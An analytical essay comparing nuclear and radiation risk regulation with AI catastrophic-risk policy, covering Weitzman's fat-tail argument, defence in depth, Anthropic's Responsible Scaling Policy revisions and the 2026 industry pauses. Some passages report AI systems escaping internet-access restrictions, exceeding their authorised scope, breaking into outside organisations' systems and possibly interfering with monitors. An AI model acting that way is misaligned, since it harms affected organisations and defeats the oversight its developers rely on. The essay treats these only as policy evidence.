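Suppose a pollutant gives each of a million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. Suppose also that there is a one-in-eight-billion chance each year of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people on Earth. Both risks cause one expected death a year, so a regulator who counted only expected deaths would spend the same on each.

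### What expected deaths leave out

The pollutant would kill more than five people in a year only about once in 1,700 years. After each death, relatives, doctors and officials would still be there to respond. Nobody would recover from the catastrophe, which would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether to count these future people, but if 100 billion more people would otherwise have been born, counting them makes the loss 13.5 times as large.

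A regulator can also learn from deaths that happen often, provided doctors can identify the cause. If the pollutant is ten times as deadly as expected, about ten people will die in the first year. But if the annual chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 times as high as expected, a century would still have a 99 percent chance of passing without one. A good safety record would therefore provide almost no reassurance.

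Insurers can set premiums for cars and houses because they see thousands of similar claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the argument that ordinary risk management depends on this kind of experience and therefore handles singular catastrophes badly.

A negligible-risk level can also be unsuitable if it ignores how many people would die at once. Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). A catastrophe just below that likelihood that would kill all of Britain's roughly 69 million people amounts to almost 700 expected deaths a year.

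### The fat-tail argument

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when nobody can put a limit on the possible loss. He was mainly concerned with global warming, but he included "runaway computer systems" in his list of other potential disasters.

His argument begins with the difficulty of learning about rare events. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700, because the true spread may be wider than those observations suggest. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", which means the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

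Weitzman then assumed that extra consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer. In his numerical examples, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. As disasters get worse, this value grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected value of a guaranteed dollar in the future is infinite. More data make the problem less visible, but no finite number of observations removes it. He called this result the dismal theorem.

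The theorem also requires that existing knowledge put no upper limit on the total loss. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) emphasised in a draft paper that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form.

He had already removed the infinity himself, by assuming that the worst possible loss has a very large but finite value. With the risk aversion he used, his equations imply that society would pay this share of its consumption to eliminate a catastrophe with probability q:

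1 − 1 / (1 + q × V)

Here V is the value of survival, as a multiple of consumption per person. Weitzman thought that estimates of the value of an individual life implied a V of about 100, but that the survival of civilisation might be worth much more.

| Value of survival (V) | Share paid to remove a 1 in 200 risk | Share paid to remove a 1 in a million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
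| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

For small risks, the share is almost exactly q × V. This is the earlier rule, p × L, with a very large loss, so the argument doesn't require a new rule once the loss is finite. It shows that the answer can depend mostly on two numbers that nobody knows well, the value of survival and the probability of the worst outcomes. An analyst who omits those outcomes because they are speculative is in effect setting their probability to zero.

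Weitzman made an exception for risks that can affect only a small part of what a person or society has. Routine radiation exposure fits this exception because it reaches a limited number of people at limited doses, but an AI catastrophe might not fit it.

Weitzman also thought the argument was weaker where people have other relevant knowledge. Astronomers know how often large asteroids have hit the Earth. Countless combinations of genes have arisen in nature, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops will overrun wild plants. No comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than people. He nevertheless judged global warming more worrying than the other disasters on his list, though he called this "little more than raw intuition" and gave detailed reasons only for crops and asteroids.

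*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, cites Weitzman's paper for the view that deep uncertainty about catastrophe warrants aggressive precaution. Weitzman was more hesitant. He thought his theorem favoured more caution about greenhouse gases but said he did not know how much more.

### Precaution when harm is irreversible or catastrophic

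The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two precautionary principles that apply only to unusual risks. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case (Sunstein, 2006, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*).

The value of keeping an option open can be calculated. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or spend a year testing it first. There is a 90 percent chance that the model is harmless and publication is worth $1 billion, and a 10 percent chance that publication leads to attacks with a net cost of $5 billion. Publishing now has an expected value of

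0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $5 billion = $0.4 billion

If a year's delay loses a tenth of the benefit but testing reveals whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth

0.9 × $0.9 billion = $0.81 billion

The developer should therefore wait, even though publishing now would be better than never publishing. If the tests revealed nothing, publishing a year later would be worth only $0.31 billion, so the case for delay depends on how much the developer expects to learn.

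*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses another reason to treat unfamiliar risks differently. When a regulator compares a well-understood option with an unfamiliar one, an analysis based on known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is if most surprises are bad. People disagree about whether most surprises from AI would be bad. A new model might unexpectedly help someone make a weapon or a vaccine.

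Some philosophers favour maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. It needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can estimate them. A regulator who applied it everywhere would accept any cost to make an extremely unlikely worst case slightly less bad. Its defenders therefore look for criteria that limit it to certain cases.

### Catastrophes on every side

Sunstein had earlier argued against strong forms of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He argued that because regulation and inaction both create risks, a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every choice (Sunstein, 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). He did not extend this objection to weaker versions, and in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he called it sensible to allow regulation of low exposures to carcinogens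 without decisive proof of harm.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a related objection to what he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He pointed out that a precaution might also cause a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of the wager make a similar objection, that a different god might punish people who believe for that reason.

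Delaying AI could also be catastrophic, because it could leave the world without a medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Weitzman acknowledged the same problem for climate change, since nuclear power and deliberate efforts to cool the planet have fat tails too. Maximin cannot guide the choice if everyone could die under every option.

Expected value calculations have the same problem when losses are infinite. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 but raise the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 1 in 10,000. If the loss is finite, the pause prevents ten times as much expected harm as it causes. If the loss is infinite, both expected harms are infinite, so the regulator can't compare them.

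Manson's objection therefore refutes the claim that any possible catastrophe justifies any precaution. It does not show that the risks of taking a precaution and of not taking it are equal, so a regulator can still act on the risk with better evidence. But the regulator must decide how much evidence makes a threat worth considering. Turner and Hartzell point out that every activity would meet too low a standard, while too high a standard would stop the precautionary principle from helping when the science is uncertain.

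The precautionary AI ratings described earlier fall between these extremes because test results had pointed to a particular danger. The same reasoning would not have justified safeguards for every computer program that could conceivably cause harm.

### Extending a curve with data and without

LNT and predictions of AI catastrophe both go beyond the available evidence, but in different directions. LNT is a straight line between two known points, the measured risk at high doses and zero added risk at zero added dose. The true risk may lie above this line, but measurements limit how far above. The data on nuclear workers allow for about twice the assumed risk.

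These limits make the worst case manageable. If 100,000 workers each receive 1 mSv in a year, LNT predicts five eventual deaths from that year's exposure. If the risk is twice the LNT estimate, the expected number is ten.

Economists who study climate change have to extrapolate the other way, from small changes to large ones. They often estimate the damage from 2 or 3°C of warming and use a simple formula for higher temperatures. Weitzman compared a common formula, in which warming of T degrees multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), with one that multiplies it by e^(−bT²). If both give a loss of 2 percent at 2.5°C, they give similar losses at 10°C (25 and 28 percent) but quite different ones at 20°C (57 and 73 percent). Economists can't tell from observation which formula is right, and both could be badly wrong.

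Forecasts of AI catastrophe also extrapolate from small harms to large ones, with even less evidence. Researchers can study fraud and failed experiments with present models, but they have never measured a global AI disaster, so they don't know the shape of the curve or how steep it might become. Jackson and colleagues report that most research on catastrophic AI risks remains qualitative and offers few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios. LNT is therefore a precedent for acting before the evidence is complete, but not for assuming that a straight line will give a reasonable estimate.

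### What would play the part of dose

Regulators can base rules on radiation dose because instruments measure it and doses from different sources add up. AI has no equivalent quantity. The computing power used to train a model becomes a worse guide to its ability as training methods improve. Test scores measure ability more directly, but an increase from 40 to 50 percent may matter much less than one from 80 to 90. Neither measure accounts for how many people want to misuse a model or how well its safeguards work. Unlike gamma rays, which strike at random, attackers also look for the weakest defence.

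Harm may not rise steadily with ability either. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that AI capabilities can emerge abruptly. Gradual improvement can also suddenly change what a model can accomplish if a task has many steps. The simulated 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used for their hacking threshold would be an example if its steps were independent and equally hard.

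| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate at each step rose from 80 to 90 percent would probably fail all ten attempts both before and after the improvement. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, which correspond to success rates of about 95.1 and 98.4 percent at each step. Evaluators who measured individual steps would therefore have more warning than those who recorded only complete attacks.

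Other obstacles could produce a plateau instead, for example if a model gives perfect advice about a biological weapon but attackers cannot yet obtain the materials.

Which kind of rule makes sense depends on how harm increases with an AI system's ability. If harm rises in proportion to ability, every reduction helps, and a duty like ALARA is reasonable. If harm jumps at some level of ability, small reductions far from that level achieve little, and a developer should stop well short of it. Radiation regulators set dose limits this way for skin burns, but AI developers would have to guess where the threshold is, so they need a larger margin.

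### Accident analysis and defence in depth

To prevent meltdowns, nuclear regulators analyse how accidents could happen and require several layers of protection, a practice called defence in depth. They do not rely on ALARA for this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts defence in depth with judging safety by expected outcomes, and argues that researchers who try to keep AI systems under control should adopt it too.

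In a reactor, the layers include the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel that holds the core, emergency cooling and the containment building. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside even though earlier layers had failed.

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to look for weaknesses. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as core damage, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose a serious pipe break happens once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling and the containment each fail 1 time in 100. The annual probability of a large release is then

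1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

This assumes that the systems fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that whatever broke the pipe disabled both safety systems, the probability is about 11 times as high. Similarly, the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima flooded most of the plant's backup generators at once, and adding more generators in the same basement would not have helped much.

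Defence in depth is probably a better precedent for AI catastrophes than LNT or ALARA. It is meant for rare events that could harm many people at once. A containment building can help even if engineers failed to foresee what damaged the core. Regulators can also require defence in depth without agreeing on the probability of a disaster, though they may use numerical safety goals to decide how much protection is enough.

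Using several safeguards also lets a developer learn about weaknesses before a catastrophe. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, checks answers with a classifier and has staff review suspicious accounts. If each safeguard independently misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and people make 10,000 such requests a year, about 100 will get past the first safeguard and one will get past the first two. All three will fail only once a century on average, but the developer can count the requests that later safeguards catch. If ten requests a year get past the first two safeguards, rather than the expected one, those two safeguards probably share a weakness.

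Some failures would bypass every layer. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the classifier or the reviewers. A capable model might also deliberately interfere with the systems that monitor it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* identifies this adversarial element as the main difference from other high-risk engineering.

Accident analysis is also difficult because no one can easily list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. Jackson and colleagues describe an attempt to adapt the method to AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings let it do and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths from these features to possible harms and from harms back to features, then report broad bands of risk and record their assumptions. This can make the search for dangers more systematic, but it cannot guarantee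 a complete list.

Emergency response is the last layer of protection, needed because prevention may fail in an unexpected way. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain as a warning. An influenza pandemic topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and officials prepared for influenza but failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

One proposal is to test government abilities, such as the power to shut down a model, against a wide range of AI scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. In a pilot, most decision rules gave similar priorities, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If that result held up, governments could prepare for a catastrophe before settling how likely it is. But the pilot team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and treated the ranking as tentative.

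### Frequent and moderate misuse

Many harms from AI resemble pollution more than a global catastrophe. For example, criminals use AI for fraud and phishing, and most individual losses are moderate.

For these crimes, a developer can measure whether a safeguard works. Suppose it applies a new filter to a million randomly chosen accounts and leaves another million unchanged. If 1,000 of the unfiltered accounts are used for fraud and the filter prevents a fifth of such cases, the filtered group will have about 800. Chance typically shifts the difference by only about 42, so a gap of 200 would be too large to attribute to chance.

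The developer can then compare the filter's cost with the losses it prevents, much as a nuclear plant can put a price on each person-rem. Safeguards against fraud don't have to prevent every case, and a regulator can tighten or loosen them as results come in. Unlike radiation, however, criminals may change their methods after the trial, and the developer would then have to repeat it.

Average past losses can still understate the harm when a few attacks do most of the damage. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million, but a sample of 100 attacks has a 90 percent chance of missing the large one and averaging $1 million. A developer that based its safeguards on such a sample would underestimate the average harm elevenfold. It can use the average for ordinary fraud, but it needs separate layers of protection against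 attacks that could shut down a hospital network or a power grid.

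## Why nuclear rules became stricter while voluntary AI commitments became weaker

A nuclear operator has to maintain its layers of protection because the NRC can close the plant if they lapse. An AI developer's layers depend mainly on commitments it wrote itself, and several leading developers have weakened those commitments since late 2024. Nuclear rules mostly became stricter. Dose limits hardly changed, but everyday practice became more cautious, and requirements meant to prevent accidents multiplied after Three Mile Island.

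### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, compares the old and new texts.

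| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Implied promise to pause training and release | Promise to delay only in narrow circumstances |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Commitment at a later level | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower being the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress |
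| Cyberattacks | Under "active assessment", without a formal threshold | Omitted |
| Existing safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

The old promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

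The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two situations in which the company must delay. In one, it has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must match them. Neither duty applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, though Anthropic has said it remains free to pause anyway.

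If Anthropic cites marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, must both approve the report.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so a pause by one company could leave the least careful to set the pace. Whether a pause would lower the total risk depends on how much it would raise the risk from other developers. Suppose Anthropic's models add 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe and two rivals add 1 point each, for a total of 2.5. If Anthropic pauses, and its customers and researchers move to the rivals and raise each one's share by 0.2 points, the total falls to 2.4.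 If they raise each share by 0.3 points, the total rises to 2.6. Anthropic's announcement included no such estimate.

Anthropic gave other reasons in the announcement. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, and its uncertainty weakened that case. Federal policy had also turned towards competitiveness. Finally, some of the later safeguards were more than any company could provide alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

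Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise Anthropic would break, and they valued the new reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. But they noted that a report that finds high risk and then justifies release is not a credible warning to governments, as a real pause would have been. They also feared other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

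Anthropic largely sets and grades its own safety goals. For example, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished building an automated method of finding ways around its biological safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal required the method to do at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays for finding such flaws. Anthropic made this demanding comparison itself.

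*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses several complaints about Anthropic from its critic Nathan Calvin, including one about the new policy. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, and had given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its model Mythos and filtering biological requests aggressively. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make large sacrifices voluntarily and still avoid binding itself to make them again.

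### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

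The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework recommend certain safeguards for the whole industry, because these safeguards achieve little unless other developers adopt them too. The company warned that its own adoption might depend on what the others did.

A condition about overall risk gives limited protection if each company measures the increase from wherever the last release left it. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the total by 10 percent, which each developer considers too little to matter. The risk is then

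1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times its original level.

### The power to compel

The most obvious explanation for the contrast is that the NRC has legal authority, which voluntary AI safety frameworks lack. In 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. There had been no accident, and the NRC did not need the owner's consent. No American agency licenses frontier AI models, so none can suspend a licence.

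Yet voluntary rules can also become stricter. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them against higher standards than the law requires. The institute had help that AI developers lack: utilities knew that an accident at one plant would hurt them all, the industry's insurer took an interest in the institute's findings, and the NRC could step in if self-regulation failed.

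Researchers could separate the effect of legal power from these other causes by comparing how one company treats the same safeguard in places where the law requires it and places where it doesn't. If the company maintains the safeguard equally well in both, legal power matters less than it appears to.

### Who can change the text

The NRC must consult the public before it changes its regulations, and its attempt to remove ALARA was apparently still unfinished in early December 2026. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. It revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026.

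The policy is easy to amend, which explains why its text changes quickly but not why it gets weaker. Some revisions strengthened it. An April 2026 revision, for example, gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. If easy amendment caused the weakening, revisions that loosen the policy should cluster just before a requirement takes effect.

Three revisions fit that pattern:

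- In May 2025 Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, the month it first applied that standard to a model.
- On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was finding it hard to rule out its lower research threshold, which would have required a formal case that the risks were under control. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement.
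- On 8 July 2026 it specified that the remaining research threshold would not be met if AI greatly speeded up research but other factors kept the overall pace steady. Its next Risk Report covered models as of 15 July.

There is also an innocent explanation, since people tend to discover a definition's flaws when they first have to apply it. Anthropic's stated reason for the July change was sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. An outside body could distinguish the two explanations by reviewing each proposed change before the company knows whether its next model will cross the threshold.

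### Who pays for caution

American utilities were local monopolies for most of the period when nuclear rules tightened. State commissions set their prices to cover reasonable costs plus a profit, so customers usually paid for new safety equipment, although in the 1980s the commissions refused to let utilities charge customers for some of the largest cost overruns. An AI developer that spends more on safeguards, or releases a model later, may instead lose customers to a rival.

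The sale of many American reactors provides a partial test of this explanation. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. One reason may be that an idle reactor earns nothing in a competitive market, so its owner gains from avoiding breakdowns. The NRC also regulated the plants both before and after the sales. Competition does not necessarily weaken safety where a regulator enforces a minimum, but it could still weaken unenforced promises.

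Anthropic's own proposals suggest how large the effect of competition might be for AI. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for a legal speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Under the proposal, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is voluntarily testing a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety research. If competition explains the difference, a company will accept a delay four to six times as long when its rivals have to wait too. The test could also be shorter because Anthropic is still finding out how disruptive a wait would be.

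### Accidents and the pauses of 2026

Three Mile Island gave utilities and regulators the same picture of what could go wrong. AI had no equivalent when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Then, in July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

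Anthropic also slowed down, postponing the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Mynavi News reports that the company will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate by then. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others.

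If accidents drive caution, companies should become more careful soon after one, whatever the law requires. The dates fit, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave as his first reason for slowing down that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, at about the same time. A company that slowed down without an incident of its own would help to separate the two causes. Anthropic is not such a company, since Claude had also broken into outside organisations' systems.

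The pauses are good evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. They also suggest a weaker link between written promises and behaviour, because Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after it stopped implying that it would do so. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also choose when to resume. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing advanced models while they slowed other work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, when it had planned to start training their successor.

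These pauses were too short to test Anthropic's argument about rivals, and the two leading companies slowed down in the same few months. A better test would be a pause of six months or more by one company alone, with data on where its customers and researchers went.

### Whether declaring a threshold crossed is costly

A nuclear worker's badge records a dose regardless of what the plant's owner wants, whereas an AI developer decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from saying that a model had done so. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

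The research threshold shows how much room there is for judgement. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If more computing and better algorithms normally increase a model's effective training ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would increase it

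9² = 81

times.

Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold increase and a factor of 2 gives an 81-fold increase, a difference nobody could measure reliably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's broader estimate of the recent acceleration, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, ranges from about 1.3 to 3.

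Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, five days after METR published its findings. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Zinner found the declaration in an amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and could not find a separate announcement on the company's website. Eight days before the declaration, Anthropic had written that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Securities law may have encouraged the company to be this open, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable for their losses.

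Investors did not obviously punish the company. It set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on the day of the filing, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. It then sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, according to TV3's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, or about $83 each. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day it announced the training delay.

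But the declaration committed Anthropic to much less than the old policy might have. The company now has to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. It has not promised to meet the stronger standards it recommends for the industry. Anthropic declared the threshold met only after reducing what the declaration would require. This fits the theory that demanding requirements discourage declarations, but its models had also become more capable in the meantime. Evidence from several companies would be more useful. If the theory is right, companies should be slower to declare a threshold met when it carries more demanding requirements, even if an outside evaluator considers the evidence equally strong.

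Letting an outsider make the declaration would remove the incentive, provided the outsider could publish its reasons. METR could not publish its reasons in full. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, to avoid helping other developers move faster. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

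### AI laws that bind

The contrast between nuclear power and AI is partly unequal because it compares law in one field with company policy in the other. AI law has become stricter while company policies have loosened. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

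The penalties vary greatly in size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European limit for these duties is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3 percent would be about $2 billion.

California's approach also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Calvin complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that a developer will write one document for the law and another that it actually intends to follow. Nuclear licensees cannot lower their obligations this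 way, because the NRC writes the rules. California could likewise set minimum contents for a framework, but legislators would then have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's promotional years

AI may be at an early stage of the path nuclear power took. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and left the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating it. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. The commission sometimes favoured promotion. In 1956 its safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe at that site. The commission allowed construction anyway, and part of the core melted in 1966, though little radioactivity escaped. Congress did not separate the two roles until 1974, when it abolished the commission and created the NRC.

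There are similarities with AI. The Trump administration has encouraged developers to police themselves, and it wants the United States to stay ahead of China, much as American officials in the 1950s wanted to lead in civilian reactors. Developers have had serious incidents without mass casualties, and concern has since grown faster than federal law. On this reading, the weakening of company promises in 2025 and 2026 is a poor guide to future AI rules, just as the permissive 1950s were to nuclear regulation in the 1980s.

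One important difference is that the commission, even in its most permissive years, decided whether a company could build and run a reactor. Congress later gave that power to a more independent agency. For AI, Congress would first have to create the power, over companies that already earn billions of dollars every month. Congress took twenty years to separate promotion from regulation, and a similar delay would be very long for AI, whose developers report that it is speeding up their own research.

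If AI follows the nuclear path, independent regulators with the power to refuse permission should emerge in the coming years and keep that power through periods without accidents. Otherwise, each new incident will bring pauses and pledges that fade once companies start racing again. Amodei's proposals include letting the authorities block the training or release of a model that fails safety standards. Congress may soon have a chance to consider them, because Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and he could veto such a law.
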